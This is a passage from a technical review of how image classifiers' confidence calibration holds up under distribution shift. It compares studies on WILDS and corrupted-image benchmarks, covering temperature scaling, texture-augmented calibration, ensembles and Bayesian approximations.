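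They say outright that their WILDS validation sets come from shifted data, and they warn that scaling may not help if the validation set is not shifted. Their results fit this explanation. They tried three forms of their loss on each of the six test sets, and scaling lowered the ECE in all nine cases on WILDS but only in five of nine on corrupted pictures. For the form that constrains only the average:

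| Test set | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 6.3% | 11.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| iWildCam | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| FMoW | 5.6% | 3.5% |

This matches the pattern in the later study, but the agreement is not independent evidence about natural shifts, because both groups probably had the same advantage in choosing the temperature. Neo and colleagues also considered only four temperatures, from 1.25 to 2, all of which lower confidence. Any of these would make a network that needed no correction underconfident, which may have happened on CIFAR-100-C.

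In their comparison, AvUC showed the opposite pattern to AugMix. AvUC is a loss that rewards a network for being confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. It raised the ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 10.2% to 25.4%, but lowered it on iWildCam from 30.6% to 20.2%, with almost the same accuracy as ordinary training. Both studies give reason to doubt that results on one kind of shift can be used to choose a method for the other. AvUC is the cleaner example because loss of accuracy can't explain its improvement on iWildCam.

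The studies agree much less on the size of the errors. Zhang and colleagues tested the same form of MaxEnt loss and found an ECE of 30.7% on FMoW, against 5.6% in the original work. On iWildCam, the later study found the lower ECE, 7.1% against 20.0%. Ordinary training reached 77.5% accuracy on iWildCam in one study and 52.2% in the other. These gaps are larger than most differences between methods within either study, so an ECE reported for FMoW or iWildCam depends on the network and training recipe at least as much as on the shift.

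One of the earlier figures also looks wrong. For ordinary training on FMoW, Neo and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.9% and an ECE of 39.8%. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so at that accuracy overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 35.1%. The rest would have to come from severe underconfidence, which is unlikely in an ordinarily trained network. The accuracy is also almost 12 points above the official baseline for the test years, and it exceeds even that baseline's 59.7% on the earlier years. Their FMoW results are therefore a poor basis for comparing methods, but the AvUC result on iWildCam has no such inconsistency.

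## Comparisons across many architectures and pretrained models

Calibration on new data depends heavily on the network and its training, so some researchers have tested many trained networks on the same images. These comparisons can show which properties occur together, such as whether accurate networks tend to be well calibrated, and this helps people choose among existing networks. They cannot isolate the effect of changing one property, because published networks differ in design, size, pretraining data, augmentation and length of training all at once.

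Accuracy and calibration are associated partly because of how ECE is calculated. If two overconfident networks have the same average confidence on the shifted images, the more accurate one has the lower ECE, even though its confidence is no more sensitive to the shift.

### 180 ImageNet networks in 2021

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 networks from 16 families. It used ImageNet, the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C and three sets of unedited pictures: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them).

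In the 2021 survey, two recent designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and best calibrated models, although Guo and colleagues' earlier work had suggested that newer and more accurate networks were worse calibrated. Larger networks in a family tended to have a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but this trend reversed under corruption for most families. On the shifted sets, accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated.

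The survey also came closer to a controlled experiment by comparing versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of one BiT network on ImageNet was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for the three versions, respectively. For a larger network, it was 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. More pretraining data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration, so it cannot explain why some families are better calibrated than others. Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture, but they infer this by elimination, and the families also differ in other ways, such as how their developers augmented the training images.

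The number of bins can produce or hide such trends. Among the BiT networks, the more accurate ones had a higher or a lower ECE after scaling depending on the number of bins. Minderer and colleagues trace this to sampling noise. For a bin with $n$ pictures, noise inflates the squared gap between accuracy and confidence on average by

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\mathbb{V}[A] + \mathbb{V}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C,A]\bigr),$$

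where $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. If accuracy in the bin is 95%, the variance of $A$ is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If accuracy is 50%, it is 0.25, about five times as large. Noise therefore raises the measured ECE of inaccurate networks more, which can make accuracy and calibration look related when they are not. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the differences between families were similar on the Brier score, which needs no bins.

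The survey's results favour choosing a more accurate network over a better-calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues simulated a system that can decline to classify a picture for a fixed penalty. They compared two BiT networks, one of which had an error rate 8 points lower but an ECE 0.9 points higher. This more accurate network had a lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than 70% of the pictures. However, the difference in ECE was small compared with the 6.4 points between two training methods with the same accuracy on iWildCam.

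### Networks that start out underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in newer networks. They compared three recent designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones, a ResNet-50, a ViT and a Swin Transformer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers whose pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images. Of the 97 shifted test sets, 95 were synthetic (19 corruptions at five severities), and the other two, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, were natural.

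On ordinary ImageNet images, the recent networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the ViT. As corruption grew more severe, the ECE of the older networks rose and that of the recent ones fell. Under the natural shift to ImageNetV2, ECE also fell for the recent networks, by 2.2 to 3.7 points, and rose for the older ones, by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

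A falling ECE sounds like robustness, but it can come from two errors that offset each other. If ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout, its average confidence on ordinary pictures was about 77%. Suppose a shift lowers its accuracy by 12 points and its confidence by only 5:

| | Ordinary pictures | Shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 74% |
| Confidence without scaling | 77% (9 too low) | 72% (2 too low) |
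| Confidence after scaling | 86% (correct) | 81% (7 too high) |

The shifted figures are invented, but they illustrate how the same network can look better calibrated under shift. They also illustrate how temperature scaling can then worsen calibration, because it removes the underconfidence that would have offset the fall in accuracy.

The measurements fit this account. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary pictures from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth severity level and by 3.4 points at the fifth. The other three correction methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels. On the natural shifts, correction still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and it worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNetV2. The researchers fitted every correction on ordinary ImageNet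 pictures, so these results apply when a developer has no labels from the new source.

Offsetting errors probably don't fully explain why the recent networks had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. The gap remained after correction, when all the networks start from roughly the right confidence, and the recent networks' confidence also rose less relative to accuracy. ImageNet-A exaggerates the contrast, though, because its photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and ResNet-50 is one of the three older designs in the comparison.

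Hekler and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration on ordinary images, in contrast to the 2021 survey. They tested only six networks, which is few for such a claim, and the trade-off between ConvNeXt and the ViT disappears after temperature scaling, with ECEs of 1.6% and 2.1%. It is also unclear why the recent networks are underconfident. They mention design, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but did not test them separately.

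### The same designs on biomedical images

The pattern did not hold well for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet versions of ConvNeXt, BEiT, the ViT and the ResNet on four collections: 780 breast ultrasound images, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, 5,586 chest X-rays of children and 109,309 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and the ResNet, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four, although the ViT had been much better calibrated than ConvNeXt on ImageNet before scaling. The breast ultrasound result is weak evidence because a test set taken from 780 images is too small to estimate ECE precisely.

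Temperature scaling worked about as well on skin lesions as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three datasets. More complex corrections outperformed it on ImageNet but were less reliable than it on these four datasets.

The researchers tested only the skin images under shift, using 15 synthetic corruptions such as noise, blur and black corners. ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen under shift on ImageNet. The change after further training on other images suggests that the ImageNet result came from training rather than architecture. Because the shift was synthetic, the study includes no medical images from a new hospital or scanner, so it cannot show which design to trust on Camelyon17.

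### Sixteen encoders for satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters with no training, as a baseline. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

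FMoW is not among their nine datasets, and all their shifts are synthetic: cloud with shadow, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five severities. They also varied the amount of training data, which changes the classifier and not the test images. Average accuracy on the four classification datasets fell steeply:

| Corruption | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
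| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

These conditions are drastic, with clouds covering the entire image at the highest severity. By comparison, the 2021 baseline on FMoW lost about 7 points of average accuracy between the earlier and later years.

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. The satellite encoders and those trained on ordinary photographs were about equally well calibrated on clean images, with ECEs of 3.4% and 3.8%. Under cloud at severity 3, their ECEs rose to 40.0% and 24.1%, and almost every encoder was overconfident. The satellite encoders had the higher average ECE at every severity of every corruption.

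Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They measured how much corruption changed the arrangement of images in each encoder's output, on a scale where 1 means no change. The satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the others about 0.61. If the output hardly changes when clouds cover the scene, nothing lowers the classifier's confidence. But one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had a stable output (0.79) and made the fewest confident mistakes on strongly changed images. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, and pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes blur and colour changes similar to the test corruptions. The survey is therefore not good evidence that satellite images themselves cause overconfidence.

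Calibration on clean images barely predicted calibration under cloud. Kendall's τ between the clean and severity-3 rankings was 0.07 for ECE and 0.39 for accuracy, where 1 means two rankings agree fully and about 0 means they are unrelated. In the 2021 survey, however, the families that were best calibrated on ImageNet generally stayed so under shift. These results are compatible because Minderer and colleagues compared networks of very different quality, from AlexNet to large transformers, whereas the satellite encoders were hard to tell apart on clean images. Three of the four classification test sets also have only about 1,000 images, so much of the clean ranking may be noise.

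Standard remedies did little. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, left the satellite encoders' ECE at 40.3% under cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many plausible classifiers, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but raised it from 3.6% to 10.8% on clean images. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the corruption increased.

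Evidence on natural shifts in satellite images concerns accuracy only. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark with unfamiliar places, sensors and periods. Satellite models lost roughly 15 to 20% of their performance on it and had no advantage over models pretrained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers that introduce satellite models and found that none reported an ECE, a reliability diagram or a Brier score.

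### Current accuracy on the three benchmarks

Most recent gains on Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW come from large pretrained models. The most common is CLIP, which was trained to match web images with their captions and can classify images by comparing them with class names. Without further training, it does badly on these datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 11.0 on iWildCam and a worst-region accuracy of 18.7% on FMoW.

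Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each dataset with a penalty for replacing its existing visual features, and report the official scores on the WILDS test sets. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) covers methods, including the earlier VDPG, that keep CLIP's weights fixed and adjust its output using a few unlabelled images from each new domain.

| Model | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-region accuracy |
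|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 baseline | 70.3% | 31.0 | 32.3% |
| CLIP, ordinary further training | not reported | 35.6 | 40.2% |
| CLIP, Morelli and colleagues | not reported | 38.1 | 42.8% |
| CLIP with VDPG | 96.0% | 46.5 | 46.4% |

The method in *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) adds another 2.1 points on iWildCam and 0.3 on FMoW. This method and VDPG both use images from the test domains, and the last row uses a larger version of CLIP, so the differences between rows are not due to the method alone.

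On iWildCam, ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP gave a macro F1 of 47.2 at familiar cameras, close to the 2021 baseline's 47.0, but beat the baseline by 4.6 points at new cameras. Pretraining therefore seems to have helped with the shift itself. The special penalty added less. Its score of 38.1 has a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs, and on FMoW a much simpler penalty on changes to CLIP's output also reached 42.8%.

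The jump on Camelyon17 is smaller than it looks, because Rusak and colleagues had already reached about 91% accuracy with a corrected DenseNet-121 and no pretraining. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an uncorrected DenseNet-121 newly trained on the official split still dropped from 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals to 78.7% and 67.3% at the two others.

Some results reported on these datasets do not belong in the table because they use different splits. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes an iWildCam training set of about 201,399 images from 323 cameras and a test set from 91 cameras, neither of which matches the official split. Its FMoW split holds out whole countries, which the official one does not. Its iWildCam macro F1 at new cameras was 22.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, against 35.6 in the table for the same version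 of CLIP. This 13-point difference is far larger than any gain in the table from a special method over ordinary training of the same model.

These results include little information about confidence. Morelli and colleagues report no calibration error, and Yuan and colleagues report only accuracy, recall and F1 for iWildCam. Accuracy does limit average overconfidence, however. A classifier with 96.0% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 4 points on average, whereas the limit for the 2021 baseline at the fifth hospital is almost 30 points. In FMoW's worst region, accuracy is still below 50%, so the limit is above 50 points, which is too high to rule out severe overconfidence. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, but the size of that benefit cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

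### Pathology models, where researchers do report calibration

In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured ECE on the official Camelyon17 splits. They passed each patch through Phikon, a transformer pretrained on about 40 million tissue images, and trained a Gaussian-process classifier on its output. They report an ECE up to 88% lower than that of other classifiers, with the largest gains under shift. This figure is hard to interpret without the absolute values, because a fall from 25% to 3% and one from 2.5% to 0.3% are both 88% reductions. It is also the best of several comparisons, and they trained each competing neural network only once.

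In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) compared CLIP with seven pathology encoders, again with a simple classifier on top. For Camelyon17, Koyun drew 20,000 patches from each hospital, half of them tumour, instead of using the official split. Training on one hospital at a time and testing on each of the other four gave 20 pairs, so the result does not depend on one unusual hospital.

More labelled patches from the training hospital generally improved calibration at the other hospitals. In another test, where the classifier moved from colon polyps to lymph-node tumours, more labels made calibration much worse. For four large encoders, ECE rose from about 23% to between 44% and 49%. More labels helped when the classifier still separated the two classes well on the new data, and hurt when it did not. The threshold was an AUROC of about 0.85, meaning that a random positive patch scored higher than a random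 negative one 85% of the time. More labels probably had these different effects because they make a classifier more confident, which helps only if what it has learned still applies.

Koyun also found that rankings by calibration depend heavily on the simple classifier, which is trained with a penalty on large weights. The developer chooses the penalty's strength. On three smaller datasets, changing it left the ranking of encoders by AUROC largely intact (average τ of 0.82), but the ranking by ECE before temperature scaling was practically unrelated to the original (τ of 0.02). A survey that ranks frozen encoders by ECE may therefore be measuring the effect of the classifier as much as that of the encoders. A strong penalty also keeps the logits small, which lowers confidence. This may be why most of Koyun's classifiers were underconfident, while most of the satellite classifiers under corruption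 were overconfident.

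## Recalibration, ensembles and Bayesian methods on natural shifts

Developers can change a trained network's confidence by correcting its probabilities or by averaging them with those of other networks. The labelled images available at that stage usually come from the same hospitals or cameras as the training data. A correction that fits those images perfectly leaves no margin for a drop in accuracy at a new source. Several popular methods work mainly by lowering confidence to add that margin, which makes the network underconfident wherever accuracy does not drop.

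### 420 networks on eight tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues made the broadest comparison on natural shifts, training 420 networks on eight tasks. The tasks include Camelyon17 and iWildCam but not FMoW, and the rest use chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and three collections of everyday pictures. For each task, they trained six designs from random weights and fine-tuned four pretrained models (five for the medical tasks), each with five training losses. This gives 420 combinations, so each was trained only once. Single runs are a weakness on Camelyon17, where results vary a lot between seeds, although averaging over several designs removes some of the noise. Some of the designs also use batch normalisation, which causes part of the problems at new hospitals.

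Roschewitz and colleagues fitted every correction on held-out images, using 30,244 patches from the three training hospitals and 7,314 photographs from the training cameras. The shifted test images came from the fourth and fifth hospitals and from both sets of new cameras. This setup tests the more common situation, in which nobody has labelled images from the new source. Zhang and colleagues had probably fitted their iWildCam temperatures on photographs from new cameras.

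### Training losses that restrain confidence

Two of the losses they tested penalise high confidence directly. Label smoothing replaces the true label $y$ with the softened label $\tilde{y}$. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. Used together, they give the loss

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde{y}_k \ln p_k \;-\; \alpha H(p), \qquad \tilde{y}_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k .$$

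$H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Roschewitz and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ for all tasks. For an easy patch in a two-class task, the ordinary training loss always falls as confidence rises. With these settings, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 99.995% for entropy regularisation alone, 97.5% for label smoothing alone and 96.3% for both.

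They also tested the focal loss, which multiplies each picture's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the true class. With $\gamma = 3$, a picture whose true class already has probability 0.9 counts a thousandth as much as it otherwise would, so making the network more confident about it barely reduces the loss.

For networks trained from random weights and without post-hoc recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks. On two of the datasets of everyday images, its ECE was half that of standard training. Neither penalty was as consistent on its own.

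After recalibration, no loss function consistently beat ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on the WILDS datasets, where label smoothing lost its advantage once they scaled the outputs of both networks. A special loss is therefore mainly useful to developers who can't recalibrate after training, for example because they have no labelled images left.

### Corrections that differ from picture to picture

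Temperature scaling divides the logits for every image by the same temperature. A better correction would lower confidence only on unfamiliar images, and two of the methods compared are designed to do this.

Energy-based calibration uses the overall size of the logits. The energy of a picture is

$$F(z) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

Logits of 8 and 0 give an energy of about −8, and logits of 2 and 0 give about −2.1. The method fits one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of calibration pictures that the network classified correctly. It fits another, $P_2$, to the energies of misclassified pictures and of pictures unrelated to the task. Each new picture then gets its own temperature,

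$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z)),$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary temperature, and the developer chooses $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimise the squared error of the probabilities. If the weights are positive, an energy typical of mistakes raises the temperature and so lowers confidence.

Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature for each new picture according to its distance from the nearest training pictures, measured in the network's internal features at several layers. It can be combined with other corrections, including temperature scaling.

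Energy-based calibration had the best published results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, particularly when combined with density-aware calibration. But it also used unrelated images that the competing methods did not have, so Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same images to the simpler methods.

### Why photographs of textures help

The added pictures are photographs of textures, unrelated to tumours or animals. Roschewitz and colleagues label each one with equal probability for every class, add them to the calibration set and fit the temperature as usual, without changing the network's weights.

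A simple example shows what the textures do. Suppose a tumour classifier produces logits that differ by 4 on each of 1,000 calibration patches, which corresponds to a confidence of 98%, and 950 of its predictions are right. The best temperature is 1.36, which lowers its confidence to 95%. Now add 100 textures, and suppose the classifier produces the same logits for them. Each texture counts as half right, so the share that the temperature has to match becomes

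$$\frac{950 + 50}{1{,}100} = 0.91 .$$

The best temperature rises to 1.74, and confidence falls to 91% on every patch. If the classifier is right on only 85% of patches at a new hospital, its overconfidence shrinks from 10 points to 6, but it becomes underconfident by 4 points at the old hospitals. With 182 classes, as in iWildCam, the predicted class receives only about half a percent of the probability in a texture's label, so the same number of textures would lower confidence further, to about 86%.

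A single temperature applies the same adjustment to familiar and unfamiliar images, so the textures only determine how much confidence it removes. Adding more textures removes more confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best amount depends on the dataset and settled on about a tenth of the calibration set. For most datasets and methods, no other amount they tried gave lower errors on both old and new sources. However, they chose this amount partly from results on the shifted test images, so the benefit at an untested hospital may be somewhat smaller.

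For individual networks, recalibration methods that used texture images gave the best calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks. Temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based calibration, and the methods did not differ significantly when all of them used textures. The earlier success of energy-based calibration may therefore be due more to its additional images than to its use of a separate temperature for each image.

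The significance tests warrant some caution because they treat each pair of task and network design as independent, although six designs tested on the same new hospital are likely to have similar errors. The agreement across all eight tasks is better evidence.

### The cost at the old hospitals

On Camelyon17, corrections with textures lowered the calibration error at the new hospitals but tended to raise it at the training hospitals, as the example would predict. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in four other tasks. They do not list iWildCam among them, so textures may raise the in-distribution calibration error less there.

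Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used. A hospital that uses software trained mainly on its own slides would get worse probabilities in return for protection it rarely needs. A company that sells the software to hospitals worldwide would probably accept some underconfidence at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

Density-aware calibration was designed for shifted data, but it did not reliably avoid the problem. It helped substantially on mammograms from other scanners. On Camelyon17 it worsened calibration at the new hospitals when combined with energy-based calibration, and it had little effect on several other tasks. One possible reason is that distance from the training images does not always indicate error. A heavily stained patch can be far from anything in the training set and still be easy to classify, while a patch that closely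 resembles the training data can be ambiguous.

Adding noise to the calibration images has a similar drawback to adding textures. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) reports that, on ImageNet-C, noisy calibration images reduced the ECE after temperature scaling from 7.7% to 4.4% at the highest severity but raised it from 2.5% to 9.3% at the lowest.

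### Adjusting the correction to the new pictures

Zou and colleagues tried to avoid this exchange by using unlabelled pictures from the new source. They fit one correction on the ordinary calibration set and another on a harder version of it. To make the harder version, they randomly discard correctly classified pictures until mistakes outnumber correct predictions by ten to one. The final logits are a weighted average of the two corrected versions:

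$$z = w\,z_{\text{easy}} + (1-w)\,z_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new pictures}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration pictures}} .$$

If the network is as confident on the new images as on the old ones, $w$ is 1 and the ordinary correction applies. If its confidence falls by a third, the hard correction gets a third of the weight. On ImageNet-C, this weighting gave an ECE of 4.3% at the highest severity and 3.0% at the lowest, so it kept most of the benefit without the large drawback.

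The gains on iWildCam were small. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50, with temperature scaling and with spline calibration, a more flexible correction that fits a smooth curve:

| Correction | Old cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Temperature scaling, adjusted | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Spline | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Spline, adjusted | 3.7% | 4.8% |

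Before correction, the network was no worse calibrated at new cameras than at old ones, and ordinary temperature scaling removed about two thirds of its calibration error at the new cameras. The method takes its calibration images from familiar sources, so this result may also help explain why scaling did so well on iWildCam in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The remaining calibration error of 4.8% is close to the 4.1-point fall in accuracy between old and new cameras in the 2021 baseline. A temperature fitted on old cameras seems nearly good enough for new ones, at least on average over all cameras.

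The adjustment relies on the network's own confidence to detect that the new pictures are harder. If accuracy collapses while confidence stays high, $w$ remains near 1 and the adjustment does almost nothing, even though a larger correction is needed. This weakness matters more on other data, such as FMoW, where ordinary networks come close to this case in one region.

### Pretrained models

In experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, networks that started from a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated on shifted images than networks trained from random weights, whichever correction they used. The foundation models included CLIP, DINOv2 and, for medical tasks, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and captions.

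The benefit seems to come from the pretraining and not from the size of these models. Among the networks that Roschewitz and colleagues trained from random weights, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. A transformer that started from DINOv2 weights was better calibrated than one of the same size that started from random weights, though part of this gain reflects higher accuracy.

Pretrained models still benefited from recalibration. Temperature scaling with textures improved the fine-tuned models under shift, and in six of the eight tasks it gave the lowest average of the errors on old and new sources.

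### Ensembles, and why textures hurt them

Averaging the probabilities of several networks can only lower their average confidence or leave it unchanged. If $p_{mk}$ is the probability that network $m$ of $M$ gives to class $k$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{mk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{mk} .$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. They are equal only when every member has the same top choice. Suppose each member has an average confidence of 90% on familiar pictures and is right 90% of the time. The ensemble's average confidence is then at most 90%, but its accuracy is usually higher than that of its members, so it will usually be underconfident on those pictures even though its members are well calibrated.

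This underconfidence is useful under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three networks and applied temperature scaling either to each member before averaging or to the ensemble afterwards. Scaling before averaging always gave lower error on shifted pictures, though scaling afterwards was better on familiar pictures in five of the eight tasks. This is because fitting a temperature to the finished ensemble removes its underconfidence on familiar pictures, and with it the buffer against overconfidence on shifted ones.

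Textures helped individual networks in every task but often harmed ensembles. On Camelyon17, mammograms and retinal photographs, they worsened the calibration of ensembles on shifted images, and even more on in-distribution images. The most likely reason is that textures lower each member's confidence and averaging lowers it again, leaving the ensemble underconfident even on shifted images. Unsigned ECE cannot confirm this because it does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, but signed errors for these ensembles would show whether it is correct.

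Whichever correction was applied, ensembles were still better calibrated than their members under shift. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member before ensembling.

Those ensembles combined different foundation models, and several copies of one model may not do as well. When Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained language model to classify comments and reviews, averaging them brought almost no benefit. They suspect that all the copies stayed close to their starting weights and therefore made the same mistakes. Their convolutional image networks also shared a starting point but benefited greatly from averaging, so the risk may be limited to some designs or tasks.

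### How much ensembles gained on iWildCam and FMoW

Seligmann and colleagues tested ensembles on natural shifts two years earlier. Their signed errors show where the improvement comes from. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on iWildCam and a DenseNet-121 on FMoW, and trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights for CIFAR-10-C. The WILDS ensembles had five members. Average confidence in the next table is accuracy minus signed ECE.

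| Test pictures | Single network: accuracy, confidence | Ensemble: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 68.9%, 90.6% | 73.3%, 80.8% |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 70.8%, 84.8% | 75.2%, 76.7% |
| FMoW, later years | 51.8%, 87.1% | 56.9%, 69.7% |

Averaging raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points in each case. Confidence fell by more than that, which accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. On iWildCam the ensemble was overconfident by only 1.5 points without any recalibration. On FMoW it was still overconfident by almost 13 points, because the single network had been overconfident by 35.

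Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that ensembles were the best-calibrated option under heavy synthetic corruption. Ensembles also kept their advantage over a single network on new cameras and new years. However, Seligmann and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, so their results do not show whether five networks are worth the extra computing. The iWildCam experiment of Zou and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Their single ResNet-50 had almost the same initial ECE, and temperature scaling brought it to 4.8%, against 1.9% for the ensemble of five.

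The ensembles' error bars also look smaller than they should, because Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks and left out a different one each time, so any two of their five-member ensembles share four members. How much averaging worsens results at the old cameras is also unknown. Most of the ensemble figures published for old cameras are nearly identical to those for new cameras, including an accuracy of 75.2% for the plain ensemble on both, which looks like a mistake in the evaluation.

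When the cameras changed, the single network's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 70.8% and its confidence from 91.7% to 84.8%, so confidence fell about two thirds as much as accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 23.6 points from clean images to the most severe corruption, while confidence fell by only 6.4. In this study, the synthetic corruption widened the gap between confidence and accuracy more than the change of cameras did, but the networks and their training differ too much to attribute that to the type of shift alone.

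### The worst region of FMoW

Pooled figures for FMoW leave open whether networks lower their confidence in the region where they do worst, which in the 2021 results was Africa. Seligmann and colleagues measured calibration separately for the region with the lowest accuracy:

| | All regions: accuracy, confidence | Worst region: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 51.8%, 87.1% | 31.0%, 83.6% |
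| Ensemble | 56.9%, 69.7% | 34.2%, 61.3% |

The single network was right on fewer than a third of the pictures from the worst region, though its average confidence on them was 84%. Accuracy there was 21 points lower than overall, but confidence was less than 4 points lower, so an analyst who judged regions by the network's confidence would hardly notice a difference.

The ensemble's confidence was 8 points lower in the worst region than overall, which is a better warning but still far too weak. No single temperature can correct this. Lowering confidence equally everywhere to remove the ensemble's average overconfidence of 12.8 points would still leave about 14 of the 27.1 points of overconfidence in the worst region, and would make the ensemble underconfident in the better regions. A model can therefore have a low ECE on FMoW after recalibration, such as the 5.7% that Zhang and colleagues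 report, and still be severely overconfident in one part of the world.

A figure caption in the study describes all the models as underconfident across all regions, but the signs in its tables contradict this. The tables are right, because one of the models has an accuracy of 37.1% and a calibration error of 44.9 points, and its confidence would have to be negative for it to be that underconfident.

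### Bayesian methods

An ensemble is one way to average over several plausible networks. Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the network's weights $\theta$ given the training data $D$, and average the predictions over that distribution:

$$p(y\mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\bigl[p(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr].$$

In theory, plausible networks agree on familiar pictures and disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers confidence where it should be low. The exact distribution is far too complex to compute for a large network, so every practical method approximates it:

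- Monte Carlo dropout is the dropout method that Ovadia and colleagues tested in 2019.
- SWAG saves the weights at many points late in training and fits a bell-shaped distribution to them.
- The Laplace approximation centres such a distribution on the finished weights and derives its width from the curvature of the loss.
- Bayes by Backprop learns an average and a spread for each weight during training.

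Seligmann and colleagues tested each of these alone and in ensembles. The table gives signed ECE in percentage points, so negative numbers mean overconfidence:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, all regions | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −21.7 | −14.0 | −35.3 | −52.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −14.1 | −13.8 | −34.9 | −52.0 |
| SWAG | −1.2 | −11.7 | −32.7 | −50.0 |
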